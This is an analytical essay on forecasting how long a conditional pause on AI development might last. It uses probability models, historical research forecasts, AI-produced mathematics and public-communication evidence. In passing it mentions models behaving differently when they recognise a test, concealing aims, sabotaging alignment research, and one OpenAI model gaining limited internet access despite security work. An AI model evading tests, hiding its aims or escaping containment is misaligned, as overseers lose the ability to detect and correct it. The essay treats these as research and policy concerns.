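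Breaking the project into parts may not correct the estimate either. Kruger and Evans (2004) reported that it reduced the planning fallacy, but Huang (2021) found no such effect when online workers broke down a to-do list. In experiments by Carney (2023), listing the parts lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance, and Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were more accurate. If experts behave the same way, those who list the parts in detail may allow more time for late deliveries and staff illness without becoming more cautious about whether a method exists at all.

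### Why a list of likely successes can be unlikely as a whole

A pause usually ends only when developers have met every requirement. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80% chance of success within five years. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all five is

0.8^5 = 0.33.

Each of the five requirements looks likely to be met within five years, but the pause has only a one-in-three chance of ending by then because all five must be met. For an 80% chance of meeting them all in that time, each would need a chance of about 96%.

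The list may also be incomplete. If the pause depends on two more unidentified requirements with the same odds, the chance falls to 0.8^7, or 21%. A planner who does not know how many are missing can average over the possibilities. If each number from zero to four is equally likely, the chance is 22%. Leaving hidden requirements out of the estimate amounts to assuming there are none, which is the least plausible number for a new field.

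Hidden requirements also tend to appear late. If auditors discover in the fourth year that models behave differently when they recognize a test, the developers have only one of the original five years left to solve the problem. OpenAI briefly experienced this in September 2026, when one of its models still gained limited internet access after weeks of security work.

These figures assume that the requirements succeed or fail independently, but real requirements have common causes of success and failure. A better understanding of how models represent goals would help with audits, monitoring and formal guarantees, and if it proves impossible, all three may fail. Suppose alignment research is equally likely to go well or badly, and each requirement has a 95% chance of success if it goes well and a 65% chance if it goes badly, so that the average is still 80%.

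| How the requirements are related | Chance of meeting all five | Chance of meeting all seven |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 33% | 21% |
| Partly dependent on how research goes | 44% | 37% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% | 80% |

Correlation of this kind makes it more likely that every requirement will be met than simple multiplication suggests, and it makes hidden requirements matter less. It also makes it more likely that every requirement will fail. If five independent requirements each have a 20% chance of failing, all five fail in about one case in 3,000. If they always succeed or fail together, all five fail in one case in five.

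Requirements can also compete for the same people. If the same few hundred specialists have to work on both audits and monitoring, faster progress on one may slow the other, and the probability of meeting both is then lower than the product of their separate probabilities. An estimate should therefore state which requirements depend on the same ideas and which need the same people.

Finke's proposed agreement would start without a list of requirements, because a new organization would spend up to five years writing the conditions for raising the limit. Finke thinks this organization might become unnecessary once experts agree on what counts as adequate preparation. Until they do, anyone estimating the length of the pause on its first day would have to guess both what the requirements will be and how long they will take to meet.

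### What is different about theory-building

Theory-building is research that has to find the right concepts and questions before anyone can look for answers. For example, a researcher who has to determine what a language model is really aiming at must first work out what "aim" means for such a model. An engineer who has to halve a monitor's error rate, by contrast, already knows what success would look like. The ordinary method of estimation fails for theory-building in three ways.

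Research may show that a requirement has to be redefined. Suppose a treaty requires a method that finds hidden aims, and researchers conclude after six years that models have no stable aims, only tendencies that change with the situation. That finding may be important, but it means the treaty has the wrong requirement. The parties would have to write a new one and estimate again how long it will take to meet.

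A result may also show that an approach cannot work. Geometers tried for about two thousand years to find a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no method works for every angle. A similar proof that a way of monitoring AI cannot work would be progress, since researchers could stop pursuing it. It would also lengthen the expected pause if no other approach was as far along.

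Researchers can't measure their progress as a fraction of a known total, because their answers can raise new questions. Suppose they have answered six of the ten questions on their list, and the answers raise five more. The share they have answered falls from 60% to 40% (6 of 15), although they know more than before. A progress report that kept the original list would still show 60%, because it would leave out the five new questions.

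### The waiting time when nobody knows the rate of success

Planners can still make a useful estimate for a discovery, but they have to include their uncertainty about how difficult it is. Suppose researchers succeed at a constant rate of λ per year. The chance that they are still waiting after *t* years is then

e^(−λ*t*).

Nobody knows λ for a problem that no one has solved, so the planner spreads the probability over many possible rates. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, with density

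*f*(λ) = *b*^*a* λ^(*a*−1) e^(−*b*λ) / Γ(*a*).

The shape *a* is larger when the planner is surer about the rate. The average rate is *a*/*b*, where *b* is in years, so for a given *a*, a larger *b* means the planner expects slower research. Γ(*a*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To get the overall chance of still waiting, the planner averages over every possible rate:

P(still waiting at *t*) = ∫ e^(−λ*t*) *f*(λ) dλ = (*b*^*a*/Γ(*a*)) ∫ λ^(*a*−1) e^(−(*b*+*t*)λ) dλ.

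The last integral has the same form as the gamma density, with *b* + *t* in place of *b*, so it equals Γ(*a*)/(*b* + *t*)^*a*. The constants cancel, which leaves

P(still waiting at *t*) = (*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*a*.

Setting this to one half gives a median waiting time of *b*(2^(1/*a*) − 1).

For *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, the median is 10 years. The chance of still waiting is 67% after 5 years, 33% after 20 and 10% after 90. The mean is infinite because the planner has not ruled out extremely low rates, which produce rare but enormous waits. The average is 24 years if waits longer than a century are counted as a century, and 46 years if the cutoff is a thousand years. A planner should therefore report the median and the chance of still waiting after several different periods, and should be suspicious of any cost estimate that uses the "expected length" of the pause.

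If ten years pass without success, the same derivation applies with *b* + 10 in place of *b*. The planner's median estimate of the remaining wait therefore rises from 10 years to 20.

This is not a sign of bad planning, because no one knew at the start whether the problem was easy or hard. If it were easy, researchers would probably have solved it by now, so their failure to do so is evidence that it is hard. Suppose the success rate was equally likely to be one per 5 years or one per 100 years. After ten years without success, the probability that the problem is hard has risen from 50% to 87%.

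How quickly the estimate lengthens depends on how much the planner knew about the rate. All the cases in the next table start with a median of ten years.

| Knowledge of the rate | Chance of still waiting after 50 years | Median remaining wait after 10 years without success |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor (*a* = 0.5) | 25% | 40 years |
| Poor (*a* = 1) | 17% | 20 years |
| Fair (*a* = 2) | 11% | 14 years |
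| Good (*a* = 5) | 6% | 11 years |
| Exact | 3% | 10 years |

Two experts could thus agree that alignment has a 50% chance of taking more than ten years and still disagree greatly about what to do if it does. Asking them what they would estimate after ten unsuccessful years would reveal this disagreement, which their medians alone would not show.

The longer wait is a serious problem for an agreement that becomes harder to maintain over time. Plan A, the scenario examined in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives researchers five years, from 2035 to 2040. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, they would have a one-in-three chance of succeeding in that time. If they had not succeeded by 2040, the median remaining wait would have grown to 15 years. By then, a secret programme would also need less time to reach the frozen frontier than it would have in 2035.

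The model leaves out the possibility that a requirement has no solution. If the planner gives this a 20% chance, the starting median rises from 10 years to about 17. After ten years without success, the chance that there is no solution rises to 33%. The model also assumes a steady rate, although more researchers, better tools or help from AI systems could raise it. Early on, the true rate may be close to zero because researchers are still doing the groundwork. In that case, a few years without a result are weaker evidence of difficulty than the formula implies.

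### What would shorten the estimate

Solving comparable problems is the most direct way to shorten the estimate. Suppose the required result is the next in a series of equally difficult problems that researchers solve one at a time. In the gamma model, every solution adds 1 to *a* and every year of work adds 1 to *b*. A planner who starts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 10 and sees no solutions in ten years has a median remaining wait of 20 years. One solution in that time would reduce the wait to 8.3 years, and two to 5.2.

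The calculation is reliable only if the problems are judged correctly to be comparable. A company may count every published paper as a solved problem, while a critic may count none of them. The parties could avoid some of this argument by choosing the intermediate problems before work begins. For hidden aims, they might choose three problems, in this order: finding an aim in a model trained to conceal it, finding one that arose during ordinary training, and predicting how that aim will change in a larger model. Each problem is harder than the one before, so quick success on the first should shorten the estimate less than the formula suggests.

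If experts record predictions before each increase in the limit, correct predictions would also shorten the estimate, because they would suggest that researchers are using the right concepts. Higher scores on an existing test would be weaker evidence.

Sometimes researchers can shorten the estimate by turning an open question into a list of ordinary tasks. For example, if they agreed on exactly what counts as a complete account of a model's features, engineers could work out how much computing power producing one would take. The answer might be discouraging, but governments could then plan with a range of times and costs instead of guessing when someone will have the right idea.

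### Whether alignment is theory-building or engineering

If alignment is mostly engineering, planners can use the schedule at the start of this section and allow for a moderate overrun. If it requires new theory, they can't have much confidence in any range of dates.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, stated the theory view in 2023. He wrote that sufficient protection would take years of work on information security and breakthroughs in alignment science that nobody could put a timeline on. He thought even decades might not be enough because the field was so new. He would have ended a pause once it was clear how to develop AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and started another before that risk returned. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through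 her. Those interests would normally give him a reason to favor continued development, which makes his support for a pause somewhat more persuasive.

Scher and colleagues give the clearest recent version of this view. They call alignment research "too nascent, and the problem too difficult", but do not try to prove that the problem is this hard. They argue that a halt is justified because success is far from guaranteed and extinction is at stake. This argument cannot be used to estimate whether solving the problem would take 15 years or 150.

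Dario Amodei treats alignment more as a matter of careful work. He writes that "with the right choices" companies can make the risks "very small". Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but sees no argument for Amodei's larger claim.

A better argument for the engineering view is that models already follow instructions in ordinary language, although nobody has a mathematical theory of human values. Developers could train a model so that following instructions outweighs its other tendencies, require it to get approval for important plans, and avoid giving it sweeping goals such as curing cancer by any means. People would then correct mistakes as they appeared, so they would not need to define good behaviour completely in advance.

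The weakness of this argument is that it assumes people can see the mistakes. A model that follows instructions because someone is watching may behave the same in every test as one that values following them. Supporters of the theory view expect the most important failures to stay hidden in this way until a model is powerful enough to make them irreversible. Experiments on hidden aims could gradually narrow this dispute, but counting the ordinary bugs a company has fixed could not.

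Meanwhile, drafters can classify each requirement separately. They don't have to decide what alignment as a whole is.

| Requirement | Kind of work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security of weights and training environments | Engineering | Testers know what a break-in is and can check a repair |
| Inspection of chips and data centers | Engineering, with difficult diplomacy | Inspectors know what they are counting, but governments have to let them in |
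| Resistance to paid attackers for a named kind of misuse | Mostly engineering | Developers can test a filter, fix it and test it again within months |
| Detection of known kinds of misbehaviour | Mostly engineering | Developers can produce examples and measure the error rate |
| Finding aims that a model conceals | Mixed | Auditors can practise on planted aims, but nobody knows how well these resemble natural ones |
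| A complete account of a model's features | Theory-building | Researchers have not agreed on what would count as complete |
| Proof that a useful AI system will not cause harm | Theory-building | Nobody has a formal definition of the relevant harms |
| Confidence that a superintelligence is aligned | Theory-building | Researchers cannot safely test the system first, so they need a reason to trust their methods |

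These classifications can change. If researchers showed that planted and natural aims leave the same traces, finding concealed aims would become mostly an engineering problem. Detecting misbehaviour might need new theory if existing monitors failed in an unexpected way on every new generation of models.

For engineering requirements, planners can give a range of dates and correct it for past overruns. For other requirements, they should estimate the chance of success by each of several dates, say how those chances would change if years passed without a result, and allow for the possibility that no solution exists. A single date for the whole pause would combine the two kinds of estimate and look more reliable than the weakest estimate behind it.

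Suppose developers have a 90% chance of meeting all the engineering requirements within five years, and an independent 33% chance of making the one discovery also required for resuming. Their chance of resuming within that time is about 30%. Spending enough to make the engineering certain would raise that chance only to 33%, while doubling the chance of the discovery would raise it to about 60%.

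Drafters who cannot accept such a long and uncertain wait can replace the theoretical requirement with an engineering one, such as requiring developers to show that they can contain a model even if nobody knows its aims. This would make the time estimate more reliable, but the requirement would be a less accurate measure of the danger. That may be acceptable for a small increase in the limit, because people could probably still contain the model. It is much less acceptable for superintelligence, because researchers would have tested containment only on weaker systems.

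## What past predictions about research show

If the timing of discoveries is as hard to predict as the waiting-time model suggests, some past forecasts of research should have been wrong by several decades, in both directions. Several famous forecasts were wrong by that much. But people retell forecasts because they were badly wrong and forget those that were roughly right, so these examples show that experts can make large errors but are little evidence of how often they do.

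### Hilbert's three problems

In a lecture at Göttingen in about 1920, David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time, reportedly ranked three open problems by how soon he expected them to be solved. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. The third problem was to show that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

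| Problem | Hilbert's reported forecast | Year of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Within his own lifetime (he died in 1943) | 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Perhaps within the lifetime of his youngest listeners | 1994 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Not within the lifetime of anyone in the room | 1930 |

Hilbert had the order backwards. Rodion Kuzmin solved the third problem about ten years after the lecture. Gelfond in 1934 and Schneider in 1935 then independently proved a general theorem that covers it (Platonic Realms, *Hilbert's Problems*). The forecast for Fermat's Last Theorem was the best of the three, since a listener aged 18 in 1920 would have been 92 when Andrew Wiles completed his proof.

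The best-known version of the story, in Constance Reid's 1970 biography *Hilbert*, relies on the memory of Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student. Reid adds that Siegel reminded Hilbert of the forecast in a letter after the third problem was solved, so Siegel probably did not invent it decades later. His account is decent evidence for how Hilbert ranked the problems, but poor evidence for his exact words. People also told other stories about Hilbert. In a popular one, he says that if he woke after several centuries, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which fits badly with expecting to see the proof himself.

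In Reid's account, Hilbert was hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians had recently made a lot of progress on it. The progress was real, but nobody knew how much work remained. A government that hears of rapid progress in alignment research could make the same mistake.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, two organizations that work with Lean certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its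 $1 million prize for a solution. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said no human yet fully understands the proof.

Recent forecasters made the opposite mistake from Hilbert's. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. One surprise does not refute a 10% forecast, because events with that probability should happen one time in ten.

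A failed attempt in the summer had also looked discouraging. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes how Claude tried more than 600 approaches to the hypothesis. In the waiting-time model, a failure like that lengthens the estimate, but the proof came about three months later, probably because the rate of success had risen. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that Alpöge's expertise played a major part in the later effort. The AI model he used may also have been stronger.

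### How long conjectures stay open

A sample of problems is better evidence than a few anecdotes. Asya Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) reports how long well-known conjectures stayed open. Researchers at AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved each one, and updated the list in 2020.

Many of these conjectures were still open, so the researchers could not simply average the waiting times. They used the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps an unsolved problem in the calculation for as long as people have observed it. The estimated fraction still open after *t* years is

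S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*/*n*),

with one factor for every age up to *t* at which a conjecture was solved. In each factor, *n* is the number of conjectures observed and still open just before that age, and *d* is the number solved at it.

Suppose mathematicians have solved three of five conjectures, after 10, 40 and 100 years, and the other two are still open after 60 and 150 years. At 10 years, the estimated share still unsolved is 4/5, or 80%. At 40 years, one of the remaining four is solved, so the share falls to 80% × 3/4 = 60%. The 60-year-old conjecture then drops out of the calculation, because nobody knows what will happen to it later. At 100 years, one of the last two is solved, which leaves 60% × 1/2 = 30%. The share first falls below half at 100 years, so the estimated median time to a solution is 100 years, compared with 40 for the three solved conjectures alone.

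Bergal fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years to the real data. At that rate, a conjecture has about a 3% chance of being solved within 5 years, 6% within 10, 26% within 50 and 45% within a century.

Bergal warns that several biases may distort this figure. The half-life would be too short if people are more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and too long if they remember conjectures because they were unusually hard. Both biases could also affect the shape of the curve. An exponential curve implies that a conjecture open for a century is as likely to be solved next year as a new one, whereas in the waiting-time model a long period of failure lowers the expected chance of success. The sample may hide this decline because obscure old conjectures that nobody solved never reached Wikipedia, or because there are far more mathematicians today to work on the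 conjectures that remain open.

A drafter who applied the curve directly to a theoretical requirement would expect a five-year pause to end without success 97% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic for alignment, since governments could pay thousands of people to work on it full time, and few conjectures have received that much effort. The data also end before AI systems began proving research-level theorems. However, alignment researchers first have to find a statement that someone could prove or refute, and the 117 years do not include that work because every conjecture in the sample already had one.

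### Fusion power and atomic energy

In August 1955, Homi Bhabha, the physicist presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades, and he expected this to solve the world's energy problems. In December 2022, 67 years later, researchers at the US National Ignition Facility first got more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered to the fuel. The reaction produced about 3 megajoules, but the lasers had drawn about 300 from the grid.

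Bhabha's error complicates the division between engineering and theory-building. Physicists in 1955 knew from hydrogen bombs that fusion worked, and everyone could agree on what a working power station would have to do. The prediction was still wrong by decades, partly because hot plasma was much harder to confine than they had hoped. Work on a testable requirement can therefore overrun by far more than the typical 20%. Planners should use that figure only for work that resembles completed projects, such as securing a data center.

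Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the opposite error. On 11 September 1933, he told the British Association that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

Rutherford did not give a date, and he was right about the methods he knew. Experimenters were firing particles at atoms and missing nearly all of them, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of a different method, in which each reaction would release neutrons that set off more reactions. Nobody knew of a suitable element until the discovery of uranium fission at the end of 1938. A planner who lists the steps to a research goal can therefore miss a shortcut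 as easily as an obstacle.

If the forecast for a conditional pause is too short, governments may reach the forecast date with the requirement unmet, no plan for continuing and a public that expected the pause to be over. A forecast that is too long doesn't stop the pause from ending as soon as developers meet the requirement, but it can lead governments to reject the pause before it starts, even though it would have been brief.

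### Superalignment and other dated plans

Alignment researchers have rarely set dates for reaching their goals. The clearest exception is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), which announced a new team that aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, to be used over the four years.

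The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run it on a very large scale. It would train that system with help from other AI models, search it for bad behaviour, and test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if the evidence convinced the machine-learning and safety communities. The announcement called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. It cited promising preliminary experiments and better measures of progress as reasons for optimism, but did not derive the four years from a list of tasks.

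The team lasted a little over ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had about 25 members, and reassigned those who remained. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received close to the promised computing power and that managers routinely refused its requests for more. One said the team was never told whether the promise meant 20% a year, 5% a year or almost all of it in the fourth year. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

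Ten months without a solution are weak evidence about a four-year plan, and weaker still if the team lacked the resources the plan assumed. Counting the plan as a failed four-year forecast would therefore be a mistake. In the Kaplan–Meier method, the team is like the conjecture that drops out at age 60, because observers know only that it had not succeeded when they stopped watching.

This case shows one way a plan with a deadline can fail: the four-year estimate assumed steady support for the research, and that support ended early. A government that uses researchers' forecasts to estimate the length of a pause should ask what staff and computing power the researchers assumed, and who has promised to provide them. That promise should be specific enough to check in the first year.

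The original deadline, July 2027, has not passed. The goal looks unlikely to be met on time because OpenAI still cannot fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, though other teams could still meet it.

Independent researchers also publish plans. John Wentworth's *The Plan* (2021) starts with resolving "our fundamental confusions about agency", which is pure theory-building, and then turns to building an AI that learns human values. Wentworth gave the plan a better than even chance of working before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. His median estimate for AGI was 10 to 15 years away. This implies that the research would probably take less than about 15 years, but he did not forecast it separately. In a 2025 update, he wrote that the plan had changed little in recent years. Neither version has dated milestones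 that an outsider could use to judge whether the work is on schedule.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, compares each year's work with the plan he published for it. Byrnes's *My AGI safety research* explains that he had spent years on the neuroscience of human social instincts and, at the start of 2025, began applying what he had learned to alignment. An annual review like this can show whether a researcher worked on what he intended to, but not how much of the problem remains.

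The scenario Plan A includes a time for solving alignment. Rodriguez and Cox describe a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and make other preparations before superintelligence arrives in 2040. Plan A proposes that governments secure that decade, but researchers might need longer.

### Whether AI now shortens the work

OpenAI's Superalignment plan depended on AI doing most of the research, which in 2023 was a hope. There is now much more evidence that AI can do research, most of it from mathematics.

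On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each family settled one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. Under Bergal's curve, mathematicians would need over 16 years to resolve that share of a set of famous conjectures. This comparison is rough, because most of the 4,000 problems were not famous and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

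Experts have only partly checked the manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

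Even a correct manuscript may be hard to use. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports, however, that experts have worked through and explained the same release's proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

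The full Riemann hypothesis is the most impressive case, but it is unclear how much time AI saved. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI and had shown to other mathematicians months earlier. They are still checking it. If it is correct, mathematicians reached the same result without AI at about the same time, after 167 years, and AI brought a verified proof forward by perhaps a year or two.

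### Solving a stated problem and finding the right one

Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. An AI model then helped produce a proof within the year. This weakens the claim that AI can do only routine work while people supply the theory. Nobody has fully understood the proof yet, so it is still unknown whether it contains new ideas or an enormous combination of old ones.

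But the model started with a question that mathematicians had stated precisely in 1859, and a computer could check the answer. A Lean proof guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the conclusion people wanted. For example, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports on OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, though a different one from the paper's.

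A harsher example comes from OpenAI's work on the mathematics of particle physics. OpenAI described one part as a rigorous construction of a theory that completes the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and most of the forces between them. A critical blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, objects that the construction has no Higgs field and so has nothing to do with the Standard Model. This is one critic's judgement of a long manuscript that few people have read, but if it is right, the model proved something about a different theory from the one OpenAI described.

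In alignment research, that kind of error could be fatal. Lean would accept a valid proof about honesty even if the definition of honesty was bad. Somebody has to judge the definition, and auditors already struggle to tell from the record of a research project whether an AI researcher has sabotaged it.

AI may also come to help choose questions, although Physics World argues that posing problems takes a broader set of skills than solving them. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the October problems itself, because the questions were too specialized for anyone at the company to have thought of. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked.

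Tests of open-ended research have been less encouraging. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a general limit, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. Still, the results match METR's finding at Anthropic, where the estimated doubling of speed applied to well-specified tasks.

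The distinction matters for the length of a pause. Suppose a requirement would take people ten years to meet without AI, and AI speeds up only the work that comes after they have found the right question.

| Finding the question | Solving it without AI | Total if AI solves 3 times as fast | Total if AI solves 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8 years | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 6.7 years | 5.5 years |
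| 8 years | 2 years | 8.7 years | 8.2 years |

If finding the question takes eight years, the total will be at least eight years, even if an AI then solves it instantly. Planners who extrapolate from mathematics implicitly assume the case in the first row, or a more favorable one.

The table also shows roughly how much restricting AI could lengthen a pause. Suppose the permitted models triple the speed and a banned one would multiply it by ten. The ban then adds almost two years to the pause in the first row but only half a year in the last. Keeping better research tools from alignment researchers is therefore most worrying if the field's problems are already well stated. If the field still lacks the right concepts, it loses less by waiting, unless stronger models would also help to find those concepts.

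A limit set at today's frontier would at least let researchers keep the models that produced this year's proofs. Destroying the weights of existing models, as the breakout-time proposal suggested, would hurt alignment research more, because alignment researchers would lose those models too. Drafters could allow one of these models to be kept in a guarded facility for safety work, but it could still be stolen, and people would have to trust research by a system whose aims they could not yet check.

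## Telling the public how long a pause might last

A government with an honest estimate of how long a pause might last still has to decide how much of it to tell the public. A headline has room for "ten years", but not for a list of probabilities by date and a warning that the estimate will lengthen if research fails.

Two people who both want more time for alignment research argued online about what to tell the public about the length of a pause. The first proposed saying that development can resume once researchers have produced specified results, which anyone could help produce. The first also thought that any estimate of the time needed would be close to a wild guess, because the results depend on theory that nobody has built, and preferred saying so to promising ten years and then asking for more. The second thought the proposal might win some support, but doubted that anyone would grant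 the hundred years that mathematicians were asking for. Many people might accept ten years as a sacrifice if someone could say for certain how much it would improve humanity's chances, but nobody can, because people with similar expertise give wildly different odds.

### How existing proposals state their length

Campaigners and researchers have handled the problem very differently. The campaign group PauseAI is the most explicit about not giving a date. Its *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a pause of "indeterminate length" and contrasts this with the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter.

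| Proposal | Length it states | What ends the pause |
|---|---|---|
| The 2023 open letter | At least six months | Not stated |
| Plan A | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 | The date |
| Finke's agreement | Five years, with two more if the parties agree | Conditions written during the pause, or the date |
| The chip-based pause of October 2026 | Ten years, or "a decade or more" | The date |
| The agreement by Scher and colleagues | No end date, potentially decades | Several conditions, including expert consensus on alignment |
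| PauseAI | "Indeterminate" | Broad consensus that developers know how to build frontier AI safely |
| The 2025 statement | No figure | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Pachocki's common limits | No figure | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |

None of these lengths comes with an estimate of how likely it is to be enough, so readers can't tell whether ten years is a cautious allowance, a best guess or the longest pause the proposers thought governments would accept.

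Leaving out the figure avoids a false promise, but the public then needs clear conditions in its place, and PauseAI's are unclear. On the same page, PauseAI asks for a broad consensus, both technical and democratic, and later for development to resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". Scientists could agree that a system is safe enough without proof. Someone deciding whether to support PauseAI would want to know which condition applies, since one could take far longer to meet than the other.

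### What happens when a promised date passes

The most practical argument for candour is that missing an announced date reduces trust. The best evidence comes from Italy's first COVID-19 lockdown, which the government originally said would end on 3 April 2020, then extended to 13 April and again to 3 May. *Expectations, reference points, and compliance with COVID-19 social distancing measures* (Briscese, Lacetera and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys of representative samples of 894, 891 and 912 Italians at three points during those weeks. Respondents said how long they thought the lockdown would really last, and then whether they would isolate more, less or the same under each of three possible extensions, presented in random order.

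If the extension lasted a few weeks, 12.4% said they would isolate less or might stop following the rules. If it lasted indefinitely, "until deemed necessary", 19.5% said so. In every case, between 63% and 70% said they would carry on as before.

Comparing the extension with people's expectations is more informative. Briscese and colleagues measured how likely people were to cut back relative to carrying on as before. This ratio was about 1.5 times as high when the extension was longer than people expected as when it matched their expectations, and 2.0 times as high when it was much longer. Among people who had believed the announced end date, any extension made the ratio 2.7 times as high. Extensions shorter than expected had little effect.

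In March, only 2.8% expected the lockdown to end on 3 April, the first announced date, and mobile phone data show that people kept their distance after the first extension. By late April, nearly 40% expected it to end on 3 May. Contact between people had begun to rise after the second extension, although better weather and falling case numbers may also explain that. A promised date seems to do the most damage when people believe it.

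Briscese and colleagues measured intentions rather than behavior, and they could not assign expectations at random. People who expected an early end may have taken the virus less seriously, although the results changed little when the researchers controlled for fear of infection in the first survey. After they controlled for surprise, an open-ended extension had a clear effect of its own in one analysis but not in another.

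A lockdown also differs from an AI pause in who has to comply. Every Italian had to stay at home every day, and could break the rules simply by going out. Only a few companies and governments would have to comply with an AI pause, while most of the public would just give up future benefits. Because most people would have no rules to break, a missed date would probably reduce their support for the pause at the next review. The Italian results may apply more directly to engineers and signatory governments, who do have to follow the rules and may have made plans for the day they end.

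The survey did not test a conditional pause either. The phrase "until deemed necessary" contains no requirement and leaves the decision entirely to the government. Briscese and colleagues recommend that authorities say in advance that they may have to extend a measure, and ideally state the specific criteria they will use to decide. Newswise quotes a related warning about the Italian study: stressing an end date "might generate falsely optimistic expectations".

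A government could try to avoid the problem by asking for only two years at a time. Briscese and colleagues mention research on this technique, which salespeople call the foot in the door. A small first request makes people more likely to agree, but later requests come as a shock. A two-year review is honest if the government also publishes its longer estimate. If officials privately expect 20 years but mention only the next two, they are still misleading people.

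### What people need the estimate for

Another argument is that the government owes the public the truth, because people bear the risk if development resumes and miss out on AI's benefits while it is paused. Someone aged 70 who hopes that better AI will help cure an illness has good reason to care whether the pause is likely to last 5 years or 40. If the government knows that 40 years is quite possible but says 10, it keeps that person from making an informed decision about whether to support the pause.

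Exaggerating confidence about when a pause will end would be a poor plan even if the risk of extinction justified a small deception. Outside experts would publish their own estimates, and opponents would quote them. A government caught exaggerating would then have trouble persuading anyone of the danger, which is the claim it most needs people to believe.

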